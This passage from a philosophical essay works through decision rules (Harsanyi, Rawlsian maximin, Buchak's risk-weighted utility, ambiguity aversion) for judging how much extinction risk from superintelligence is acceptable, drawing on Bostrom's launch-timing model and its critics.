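The option to wait greatly reduces the risk that a party should accept. She would accept a 97% risk if the alternative were never to develop AI, but if the risk is falling by 10% a year, she should not launch until it is down to 19%. A larger benefit barely changes this launch threshold. If successful AI let people live forever, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, although the break-even risk in the choice between now and never would rise to 100%. A party who waits can still receive the benefit, so its size matters much less than her chance of living long enough to receive it.

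The model probably overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's figure is higher because it uses a constant death rate that leaves the average person about 40 more years, whereas real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply towards its end. If 0.8% of people die each year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a launch point of about 6% instead of 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 20% should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice because the people alive today would age in the meantime, but Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on this simplification.

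Delay also brings back the conflict between old and young. When the only choice was between now and never, both the woman of twenty and the man of eighty would have accepted a risk above 95% for 1,400 years of life. But a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has an annual death rate of 0.07%, the same as after successful AI. She loses nothing by waiting as long as she stays that healthy, so she should want developers to hold back while the risk is still falling. The man has 8 years left, or an annual death rate of 12.5% in this model. If the risk falls by 10% a year, he should want them to launch as soon as it is below 54%. A party behind the veil has to weigh the chance of being either. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would shorten the wait, because those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

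### When to wait

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a delay matters. Before developers have a superintelligence, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one is ready but not yet widely used, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects a short period of rapid safety progress, followed by slower gains as the easy problems run out. In this version of the model, it is often best to get a system ready quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The early burst of safety progress is his assumption, though a plausible one, and without it there would be less reason to hurry.

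In another version, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time further safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These tests can separate a terrible system from one that might be acceptable, but Bostrom admits that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. That is a serious weakness if the right launch point is 6% or 19%, because a party could not tell whether she had reached it.

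Better medicine could make waiting less deadly. If researchers slowed age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, Bostrom calculates that people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. That would give the risk from AI time to fall to a very low level. Critics fairly complain that he treats such a breakthrough as a side case and gives no probability for it, although it would save many of the lives that superintelligence would. Someone who thought it had a good chance of arriving within 30 years would have a higher F and a better reason to wait, as would anyone who expects less advanced AI to speed up medical research.

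Others object that Bostrom leaves out much of what people care about. Someone may want her children to grow old or humanity to continue, and those wishes count towards her utility in Harsanyi's sense even if we ignore the interests of future generations. Bostrom thinks that concerns for relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake but a granddaughter might want to hurry for her grandmother's. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, so anyone who holds it strongly should wait longer than his tables indicate.

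An actual pause might go badly in ways that none of these models include. Bostrom notes, for example, that work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a ban, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban would be harder to evade but might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

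One of his worries is that the people in charge may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so always have reason to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group in the same position would have replaced them. Each group could apply the formula correctly to its own members, and the launch would still never happen. A party behind the veil would not decide this way, because she might be one of the people who die during the wait.

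## One chance that everyone dies, compared with the same deaths spread out

Waiting for safer AI lowers the chance that everyone dies, but some people will certainly die during the wait, about 62 million each year. Bostrom's formula treats a person's death during the wait as just as bad as the same person's death in an extinction, though many people would disagree.

Suppose eight billion people face one of two options. Under option A, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies at once. Under option B, a randomly chosen 1% of people die for certain. The expected number of deaths is 80 million either way, and neither option brings any benefit, so the only question is which is worse.

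Under both A and B, each person has a 1% risk of dying. If everyone has 40 years left, a party behind the veil can expect 39.6 years under either. A party who follows Harsanyi is therefore indifferent, as long as she counts only the remaining lives of people alive now.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, describe a small version of this choice. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the lifeboat is designed for two. The skipper can hold a fair lottery for the seats, so that two passengers certainly die, or he can let all four board, in which case the lifeboat has an even chance of sinking and drowning them all. Each passenger has a 50% risk of dying either way. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes will hold the lottery, someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate will fill the lifeboat, and someone who cares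 only about expected deaths will be indifferent. They also suggest that people may value a shared fate because death may be easier to face in company. Soldiers might therefore prefer to patrol a dangerous area together, even if patrolling separately were no riskier for any of them.

### Why a cautious rule can favour the risk of extinction

Maximin sounds like a rule for people who want to avoid catastrophes, but the verdict depends on what exactly the chooser compares:

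| What the chooser compares | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected years | 39.6 | 39.6 | Neither |
| The worst that could happen to her | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| The lowest expectation of any person | 39.6 | 39.6 | Neither |
| The expected years of whoever is worst off in each outcome | 39.6 | 0 | A |

The last row is the ex-post version of the difference principle that Gustafsson examined. Under A, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, in which case the worst-off person has 40 years. Under B, the worst-off person is certain to die. Someone who applies this version therefore chooses A, the risk of extinction. Rawls's own version is ex ante and compares people's expectations, as in the third row, so he is not committed to this result.

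The ex-post version favours A because it depends on how badly off the worst-off person is, not on how many people are in that position. One death lowers the minimum to 0, and a billion more cannot lower it further. The rule therefore favours making it as likely as possible that nobody dies, which a single all-or-nothing risk does. Someone who followed it strictly would accept a 99% risk of extinction to avoid the certain death of one randomly chosen person, since the worst-off person could then expect 0.4 years instead of none.

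A defender could point out that somebody dies today under either option, so the minimum is 0 in both. But the usual tie-breaker then compares the next-worst positions, then the next, until it reaches a position that only B's victims fill, and A wins again. The chooser will prefer B only if they look first at the worst outcome for society as a whole and compare people's positions within it. In B's worst outcome, 99% of people survive, while in A's nobody does.

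### Fair chances and equal risks

The economist Peter Diamond thought that Harsanyi's rule overlooks whether people's chances are distributed fairly. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's similarly titled article, he objected that a utilitarian is indifferent between giving Ann a prize outright and tossing a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it, although only the toss gives Bob a chance. The earlier example of two patients and one dose of medicine rests on the same intuition.

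Diamond's objection does not help to choose between A and B, because both give everyone the same chance of survival. It would matter if B's victims were not chosen at random. For example, if everyone knew in advance that the 1% would all come from one country, people there could complain as Bob does. Everyone faces the same extinction risk from AI, since nobody can buy a lower one, but some people could still impose that risk on others who have not agreed to it.

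The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) showed that preferring to spread risks evenly between individuals conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. People who have this preference and judge a disaster by the number of deaths must be risk-prone about that number, meaning that they would prefer a gamble to a sure loss with the same expected deaths.

Two people are enough to see why. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each of them instead has an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The expected number is still one. Let u(d) be the utility of d deaths. Someone who prefers the equal risks must think that

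¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which is the same as

u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2)

So the first death must matter more to her than the second. If each further death matters less than the one before, the death of eight billion people is less than 100 times as bad as the death of 80 million, and she should prefer A to B. For example, if the badness of a disaster rises with the square root of the number of deaths, B is ten times as bad as A. Someone averse to catastrophes might instead think that badness rises with the square of the number, which makes A 100 times as bad as B.

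Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) report that most people they asked were averse to catastrophes, preferring the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N people to an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. This is evidence against Keeney's equity condition as a description of what people want. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because independent risks of 1/N would rarely kill more than a handful of people.

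Someone who values equal risks can still choose B despite Keeney's result. The conflict arises because a single utility function for the number of deaths has to express both a concern for equal risks and an aversion to catastrophes. Keeney's later paper with Robert Winkler, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, includes the fairness of the process, the fairness of the resulting deaths and the loss of life itself as separate parts of one model. Someone who uses such a model can say that A and B are equally fair as processes and choose B because she is averse to catastrophes.

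### Judging equality once the outcome is known

Diamond's supporters often look at how equal people's expectations are before the outcome is known. The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks this can be irrational. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he imagines a change in the climate that will either hurt the tropics and benefit the far north and south, or do the reverse. Both results are much worse overall than no change, but nobody knows who will lose, so each person's expected welfare may stay the same. Someone who compares only expectations would call the change harmless, although she knows she will regret it.

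An alternative is to score each possible outcome with a formula that gives extra weight to the badly off, then average the scores, weighted by probability. The usual formulas of this kind have a different fault, which is that they can overrule everyone for the sake of equality even when everyone would share the same fate either way. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left, values each year equally, and could have 1,400 years at a 90% risk of extinction. Each person expects 140 years from the gamble and wants to take it. An evaluator who adds up the square roots of people's years refuses it, because 10% of √1,400 is about 3.7, which is less than √40, or about 6.3. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe people who want more equality than Harsanyi's theorem allows as having to choose between irrationality and paternalism.

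Fleurbaey avoids both faults by converting each outcome into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of those levels. With the square-root formula, the evaluator averages the square roots of people's years and squares the result. Under B, 99% of people have 40 years and the rest have none, which is as good as everyone having (0.99 × √40)², or 39.2 years. Under A, there is a 99% chance that everyone has 40 years, so the expected value is 39.6 years, slightly better than B. This evaluator would accept an extinction risk of up to about 2%, or 160 million expected deaths, to avoid the certain deaths of 80 million people.

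The preference for A therefore does not depend on the extreme form of maximin. Fleurbaey considers a hazard that gives each of two people a 50% risk of death. For any inequality-averse evaluator of the kind he describes, reducing the hazard is most important if it is certain to kill exactly one of them, less important if their risks are independent, and least important if they live or die together. He admits that people may find it odd to treat the shared risk as the least serious, but attributes this to an "illusion" about avoiding catastrophes. He thinks disasters affecting a whole population seem especially bad because people worry that later generations might never exist. His model excludes that worry because it assumes a fixed population that already includes any future people who matter.

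That assumption is reasonable for most disasters but fails for extinction. If A happens, nobody is born afterwards, so the population is not fixed and his reason for calling the intuition an illusion no longer applies. He does show, however, that concern for equality among a fixed group of people gives no reason to fear a shared death more than scattered ones.

His approach also has a drawback, which he discusses at length. It can make the evaluation of a risk depend on people whom the risk does not affect. Suppose that Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0, and that Bob has 2 whatever she does. If Ann were alone, neither option would be better, because her expected welfare would be 2 either way. With Bob there, the worst-off person has 2 if Ann plays safe and an even chance of 2 or 0 if she gambles, so an evaluator who gives priority to the worst off wants her to play safe.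 In practice, most of the people whom a risk cannot affect are dead. Evaluators of this kind would have to know how well past generations lived before they could judge the risks of AI, or else leave those generations out and let their verdict depend on when they make it.

Fleurbaey proves that two principles together require us to rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. The first is that when some people share a risk equally and it affects nobody else, their own expected utilities should settle whether they take it. The second is that we should not prefer an option that is certain to turn out worse. A and B are equally good on any such weighted sum, so anyone who prefers A because it treats people more equally has to give up one of the principles. Fleurbaey thinks giving one up is tolerable, since it does not seem strange to avoid risks that could leave people worse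 off than their ancestors.

### Killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years

An objection to Bostrom's simplest calculation depends on the difference between a shared risk and certain deaths. On his figures, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. In a footnote, he says that the probability can be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A critic applies this reading to a case where killing 97% of people would give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average person could then expect 42 years instead of 40, so by the same arithmetic the killing increases life expectancy.

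Almost everyone would find killing 97% of people monstrous, and the critic argues that the gamble is worse. If 3% of people survive, they can have children and humanity goes on, whereas the gamble will probably end it. So anyone who gives even slight weight to later generations should prefer the killing to the gamble, and anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too. Choosing the survivors at random, or sparing whole families, would remove some of the differences between the cases, but the killing would still be unacceptable.

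Bostrom replied that his model identifies only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out other considerations, including how the benefits are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat a programme of killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good. He also noted that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes.

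The point about unequal outcomes is Fleurbaey's, and it does separate the two cases. Someone who follows ex-post maximin accepts the gamble at a 96% risk, since the worst-off person can expect 56 years instead of 40, but refuses to kill anyone. She must also accept the odd consequences of ex-post maximin, however. The milder square-root evaluator would approve of killing up to 83% of people, because (0.17 × √1,400)² is just over 40. A moderate dislike of inequality is therefore far from enough to explain why the killing is wrong.

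The distinction between killing people and allowing progress explains it better. Most people think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save several others, and calculations of average lifespans don't reflect that belief. But the distinction gives some decision-makers a better defense than others. A government that declines to ban AI can say that it is allowing something to happen. A company that launches a system it believes has a 30% chance of killing everyone is closer to killing, although it hopes nobody will die.

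The critic answered that the objection also applies to Bostrom's later models, with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it has reached 32%, and the equivalent deal would kill about a third of humanity. The comparison is useful at any level of risk, because people find it much easier to imagine a third of the people they know being dead than a 32% risk of extinction. But it can't settle the matter alone, because a policy that is certain to kill some people isn't always monstrous. For example, it may be reasonable to offer everyone a vaccine that is known to kill one person in a million. Much depends on who benefits and whether they agreed.

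### What the veil adds when everyone shares one fate

The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but nobody can favour herself in the choice between A and B. A woman who knows that she is 20, healthy and rich faces the same 1% risk under both, and so does a man of 80 with a failing heart. If they care only about their own survival, they have no reason to prefer A or B, with or without the veil. A preference would need another basis, such as concern for other people, a judgement about inequality, or the loss of later generations.

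Harsanyi's party can take account of such concerns if people really have them. B would leave most survivors in mourning, because someone with 100 friends and relatives would lose one of them on average. If everyone dies under A, nobody is left to grieve, but many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Suppose that the deaths under B would harm each survivor as much as losing a month of life. The expected harm to a party is then 0.99 months. Under A, she has a 1% chance of losing humanity's future, so she prefers B only if humanity's survival is worth more than 99 months of life to her, or a little over eight years. The choice therefore depends on how strong these concerns are, which the veil of ignorance does not determine.

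The difference principle also has little to add about extinction itself. It tells people how to divide benefits and burdens, and extinction leaves nobody to divide them among. Everyone has 0 further years, so an egalitarian who looks only at remaining life would have to call the outcome perfectly equal. People still differ in what they would lose. The woman of 20 loses 60 years and the man of 80 loses eight. A rich person loses a comfortable life, and a poor or sick person may lose a much harder one.

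Bostrom distinguishes several ways of deciding which of these people is worst off. If we count the years people have left, the old are worst off, and giving them priority is a reason to launch sooner. If we count the years they have already lived, the young are worst off, which is a reason to wait. Bostrom rejects counting past years alone. In his example, a child of ten and a woman of twenty will both die at thirty unless treated, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to fifty. He thinks it implausible that the child has the stronger claim merely because the child has lived for less time.

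He finds it more plausible to count the total length of a life. In rich countries this still tends to favour the old, because children can expect decades of medical progress. He suggests that people of about 80 may have the shortest expected total lives. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die in infancy, but he finds that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

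All of these comparisons describe how people would fare without AI. The ranking changes if we look at how they would fare in an extinction. A woman of 85 and a child of five would die on the same day, but the woman would have had a long life and the child only five years. Measured over whole lives, the youngest people would have the strongest complaint.

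## Decision rules between maximin and expected utility

A party who follows maximin rejects advanced AI if it carries any risk of extinction, while a party who follows expected utility may accept a risk as high as 97%. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules between these two, and two versions of the gamble help to compare them. In the wealth version, F is 6 and S is 7, the values that one of Jones's formulas gives to an average American's life today and with unlimited wealth. The break-even risk under expected utility is then about 14%. The longevity version uses Bostrom's figures, where F is 40 years and S is 1,400 years, and the break-even risk is about 97%.

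### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a person give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) illustrates it with a man who can keep a dull, secure job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of giving him a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

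Buchak describes these prospects as steps up from the worst outcome. The man is certain to get at least 1. He has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of another 1. If he weights each step by its probability, he gets the start-up's expected utility, 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, and he joins. A cautious man might give the uncertain steps less weight. If he squares the probabilities, the sum is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and he stays where he is.

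The function that turns the probability of each step into its weight is his risk function, r. It gives an impossible step a weight of 0 and a certain step a weight of 1, and it never gives a likelier step less weight than a less likely one. For an option with three outcomes, whose utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

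If r(x) = x, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = 0 for every x below 1, only the worst outcome counts, so the rule becomes maximin.

The worst outcome of developing AI is 0, and the only better outcome, S, has probability 1 − p. The value of developing is therefore r(1 − p) × S, and the value of forgoing is F. With r(x) = x², a party develops AI if (1 − p)² × S is greater than F, so her break-even risk is 1 − √(F/S). That is about 7% in the wealth version and 83% in the longevity version.

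Buchak thinks a person can have a coherent risk function that is still unreasonable, like someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident. According to Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), Buchak has suggested that a reasonable person can care about the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times as much as the better half. At that limit, r(½) is 1/6, which corresponds to k of about 2.6 for functions of the form xᵏ.

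| Risk function | Break-even risk, wealth version | Break-even risk, longevity version |
|---|---|---|
| x (expected utility) | 14% | 97% |
| x¹·⁵ | 10% | 91% |
| x² | 7% | 83% |
| x²·⁶ (near the limit of reasonable caution) | 6% | 75% |
| 0 below certainty (maximin) | 0% | 0% |

Adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk lowers the limit by less than a quarter in the longevity version and by more than half in the wealth version. To get a limit of 10% in the longevity version, a party would need an exponent of about 34, and she would then give a 50% chance of a benefit less than a ten-billionth of the weight she gives a certain benefit. If a 75% risk of extinction seems absurdly high, Bostrom's figures for F and S are a better explanation than people's attitudes to risk.

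Even the fall from 14% to 7% may count some caution twice. Jones infers from what people pay to avoid small risks of death that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. Someone who squares probabilities treats a small risk as about twice its size, so the same payments imply that a year of her life is worth only 3 years of consumption. Jones's formula then has a ceiling of 4 instead of 7, F/S is 3/4, and her break-even risk is 1 − √0.75, or about 13%. Similarly, a woman who values 40 certain years as much as a 90% chance of 1,400 has a break-even risk of 10% whichever rule describes her. The longevity version doesn't have this problem, because its F and S are numbers of years that weren't inferred from choices between risks.

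Buchak's rule gives up independence, one of the four axioms behind Harsanyi's argument. Many people seem to violate this axiom when faced with a lottery devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which Mogensen describes. One of 100 tickets will be drawn. You can have $1 million whichever ticket is drawn, or you can have $1 million for tickets 1 to 89, $5 million for tickets 90 to 99 and nothing for ticket 100. People typically take the certain million. If tickets 1 to 89 instead pay nothing under either option, people typically prefer the chance of $5 million. Someone who satisfied independence would not switch, because the change is the same for both options. A cautious risk function explains the switch, because the 1% chance of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is a certainty.

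Behind the veil, a party can also be cautious about who she will turn out to be. In the society of two people who have 10 and 70 years left without AI, a party with r(x) = x² values forgoing AI at 10 + ¼ × 60 = 25 years instead of the average of 40. Her break-even risk rises from 83% to 87%. Caution about being the older person therefore makes her more willing to develop AI, unlike caution about extinction, which makes her less willing.

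### How cautious the parties should be

People can reasonably differ in how much risk they will take, so parties who don't know their own attitudes to risk need some way to choose one. Buchak looks at how we decide for people we don't know well. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. If the two injuries are equally likely, he might reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you could use heat.

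Buchak generalises this into what she calls the Risk Principle. When you choose for someone else, you should assume that he has the most cautious attitude within reason, unless you know that his attitude is different, in which case you should use his. She justifies this by the complaints people could make afterwards. If you use heat and it leaves him in intense pain, the chance that he had a spasm is a poor justification for not using ice. But if you use ice and it leaves a spasm untreated, the chance that he had a pulled muscle is a good justification. You owe a stronger justification to a person who ends up badly off, but you also owe some justification to a person who ends up fairly well off and could have done better, so Buchak stops short of maximin.

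Parties who follow this principle reach a view between Rawls's and Harsanyi's, which Buchak calls relative prioritarianism. Everyone's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count more. In the earlier example, one arrangement gives three people 4, 5 and 6, and the other gives them 1, 10 and 13. With the most cautious reasonable function in the table, a party values these at about 4.4 and 4.3. She narrowly prefers the first, the one a maximin party would also choose. If the worst-off person in the second arrangement had 2 instead of 1, its value would rise to about 5 and she would switch.

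Buchak cites a study by Erik Nord as some evidence for treating choices for others differently from choices for oneself. People who judged distributions of health outcomes gave the worst-off roughly five times as much weight as the best-off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. She considers this consistent because each of us may take extra risks with our own life but not with a stranger's.

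Her argument covers only arrangements in which everyone knows what each position will provide. Applying it to extinction is a further step, although the Risk Principle seems to apply, since anyone who launches advanced AI is choosing for billions of strangers. The acceptable risk of extinction would then be at most 6% in the wealth version and 75% in the longevity version. The option that looks riskier would still sometimes be allowed. In the longevity version, a patient with a week to live would accept a risk of nearly 99%, even with the most cautious reasonable attitude.

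The principle may be too strict. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that it would require you to choose the cautious option for your acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that he would object to the risk. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations although some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. But he accepts a weaker version, which gives extra weight to the more cautious people when a choice could seriously harm those affected. For example, suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back even if she knows that five would go on and only three would turn back. It is unclear how much extra weight the cautious should get, and in the wealth version a small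 difference in that weight could decide whether a party accepts a 5% risk, the median researcher's estimate.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's use of the equal-chance assumption, not to the Risk Principle. To calculate a risk-weighted sum, a party must know how many people would occupy each social position under every principle she considers. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. For example, under average utilitarianism, the size of each class would depend on what wages persuade people to do necessary jobs, how they value leisure and how much they envy one another.

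In a 2023 article, Buchak asked what would follow if the parties knew the sizes of the classes. She argued that the veil should not hide these sizes, because a party could not use them to favour herself. Weithman replied that Rawls wanted more from the veil than impartiality. If the parties chose a principle because of the classes it would produce in their own society, the principle would hold only for societies like theirs. Nobody could then use it to criticise the conditions that produced those classes, even if those conditions were unjust.

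This is a better reason than fairness for hiding the numbers, but it applies only to the most fundamental principles. Weithman allows that Buchak's framework may suit questions such as how to share scarce medical resources or pay for climate measures with uncertain benefits. The gamble seems closer to these questions, because parties who knew nothing specific about their society could not consider it.

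### When nobody knows the probability

Buchak's rule still requires a value for p, but a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 does not. A person who follows Hurwicz's rule considers only the best and worst outcomes of each option, giving the worst a fixed weight α, between 0 and 1, and the best a weight of 1 − α. If α is 1, she follows maximin. Developing AI has a value of (1 − α) × S, so she chooses as she would under expected utility if p were α. She forgoes AI if α is above 14% in the wealth version, or above 97% in the longevity version.

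The difference is that α describes her temperament and does not change with the evidence. Even if researchers proved that the risk was one in a million, she would still treat it as α. She would also be indifferent between two AI programmes with the same best and worst outcomes, even if one were much more likely to reach the best. If extinction is also possible without AI, her choice reverses suddenly, much as it does for the party who follows maximin, and she develops AI at any α below 1.

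In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses whatever evidence there is. A person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability she finds credible, then judges the option by the lowest result. Suppose she thinks p lies between 1% and 20%. Developing AI has its lowest expected utility when p is 20%, so its value is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 in the wealth version and 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 in the longevity version. She forgoes AI in the wealth version and develops it in the longevity version.

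| Rule | Value of developing, wealth version (F = 6) | Value of developing, longevity version (F = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0, so forgo | 0, so forgo |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | 3.5, so forgo | 700, so develop |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, with p from 1% to 20% | 5.6, so forgo | 1,120, so develop |
| Expected utility, with p = 10% | 6.3, so develop | 1,260, so develop |

If new evidence lowered the top of her range to 10%, she would develop AI in the wealth version too. She can also take account of other dangers without suddenly reversing her choice. If the chance of extinction without AI were at most 1%, and successful AI would remove it, forgoing AI would be worth 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, still more than 5.6.

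Her choice now depends on which probabilities she considers credible. If she considered every value from 0 to 1 credible, she would follow maximin. Even in the longevity version, she would forgo AI if she considered it credible that superintelligence had a 98% chance of killing everyone, because 0.02 × 1,400 is only 28. A single pessimist whom she finds credible can therefore decide her choice, however many optimists disagree.

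Someone who follows the rule is also pessimistic about benefits. Suppose she finds it credible that successful AI would add only ten healthy years to an ordinary life, so that S would be 50. The worst credible value of developing AI is then 0.8 × 50 = 40, which equals F. Sunstein fairly criticizes this rule when he points out that an unknown chance of a miracle deserves the same attention as an unknown chance of a catastrophe.

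The economist Nehring (2016) warns that a model of this kind may fit someone's choices and suggest what she is thinking, but no formal argument can establish this from her choices. In the gamble, a woman who considers a range of probabilities up to 20% and acts on the worst behaves just like one who firmly believes that the risk is 20%. Anyone trying to change her mind would need to know which she is, because better evidence about the rest of the range would matter only to the first.

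### Ambiguity and ignorance behind the veil

Ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Many people dislike it, and would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson thinks this attitude, ambiguity aversion, is a form of risk aversion. He argues that if Buchak is right that the parties should be cautious about risk, they should also be averse to ambiguity. As Chung reports, Stefánsson concludes that such parties would choose a form of egalitarianism he calls distribution-sensitive utilitarianism. He suggests that if such small changes in how we model the parties lead to different principles, the veil may be unable to settle the debate between the main theories of distribution.

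Ambiguity aversion seems more clearly relevant to the risk of extinction than to uncertainty about identity. The equal-chance assumption gives each party known odds of being anyone, but nobody knows p, the probability of extinction. An ambiguity-averse party would prefer a known 10% risk of extinction to a risk that could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. She would therefore value research that narrowed the range, even if its midpoint stayed the same.

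Another approach is to drop equal chances and treat the party as ignorant of her odds of being anyone. Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, represent this ignorance as the set of all possible probability distributions over the people in a society. Under their most restrictive conditions, the theorem in *The ignorant observer* is that the observer ranks options by

θ × (lowest expected utility of any person) + (1 − θ) × (average expected utility)

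where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the observer. If θ is 0, this is Harsanyi's criterion, and if θ is 1, it is Rawls's. Applied to the arrangements with welfare of 4, 5, 6 and 1, 10, 13, it gives 5 − θ for the first and 8 − 7θ for the second, so the observer prefers the first if θ is above one half. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality cannot decide between Rawls and Harsanyi, since an observer with any θ treats everyone alike.

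A more Rawlsian observer, with a higher θ, often accepts more risk from AI. Take the earlier society in which half the people consume $40,000 a year, the other half consume $10,000, and successful AI would make everyone rich. An observer with θ = 0 accepts a risk of up to 36%, the same limit as under expected utility. An observer with θ = 1 accepts up to 57%, because she considers only the poorer half, who have less to lose. A higher θ makes her more cautious about which person she will be, but it doesn't change how she treats the risk of extinction, which enters through each person's own expected utility.

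Kurtulmus argues in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the parties face uncertainty even if they know that they have an equal chance of being anyone. In his view, continuity fails between some of the outcomes they face, and nobody can know exactly where it begins to fail, because the language we use to compare outcomes is vague. If he is right, a party may be unable to say whether any possible gain could make extinction worth risking, and a break-even risk above zero exists only if some gain could.

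### Futures worse than extinction

Each of these rules gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and in the discussion so far extinction has been the worst outcome. If some futures are worse than extinction, that extra weight can count against survival. Pettigrew develops this argument against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that the people in it live well.

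He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works to bring about a painless end to humanity. In his model, there are four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live extremely happy lives for a billion years, which he counts as 10¹⁹ units of value, one for each year of life. In the worst, the same number of people live for just as long in misery, perhaps as slaves of a small group, and the value is −10¹⁹. The probabilities are his own assumptions. The last column gives the weight that each future receives from someone with the risk function x¹·⁵:

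| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so a person who follows expected utility gives to the Happy Future Fund. If her donation cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life, compared with about 7,000 years from saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness. But with a risk function of x¹·⁵, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. A person with that function judges humanity's prospects to be worse than extinction, so Pettigrew calculates that she should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

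She need not be unusually timid. A birdwatcher with the same risk function who values each new species equally would rather be sure of seeing 36 than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Buchak counts much greater caution than that as reasonable. Pettigrew adds that if those who choose for others must give extra weight to the cautious, even people who don't mind risk should reach the same conclusion, because most people are cautious and future people probably will be too. A party who follows maximin would go further and prefer certain extinction to any future in which lasting misery is possible.

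Pettigrew does not recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. He says many people will take the argument as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or the assumption that only outcomes matter morally, and he remains undecided. One reply he considers is that art and science make a happy future better than the happiness of its people alone would, in which case the conclusion may no longer hold. With an exponent of 1.5, it fails once the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed, but with an exponent of 1.6 even an eightfold increase is not enough to change it. If donors can also improve the future as well as make it more likely, working for a better future soon becomes the better choice for someone with an exponent of 1.5, though not for someone with an exponent of 2.

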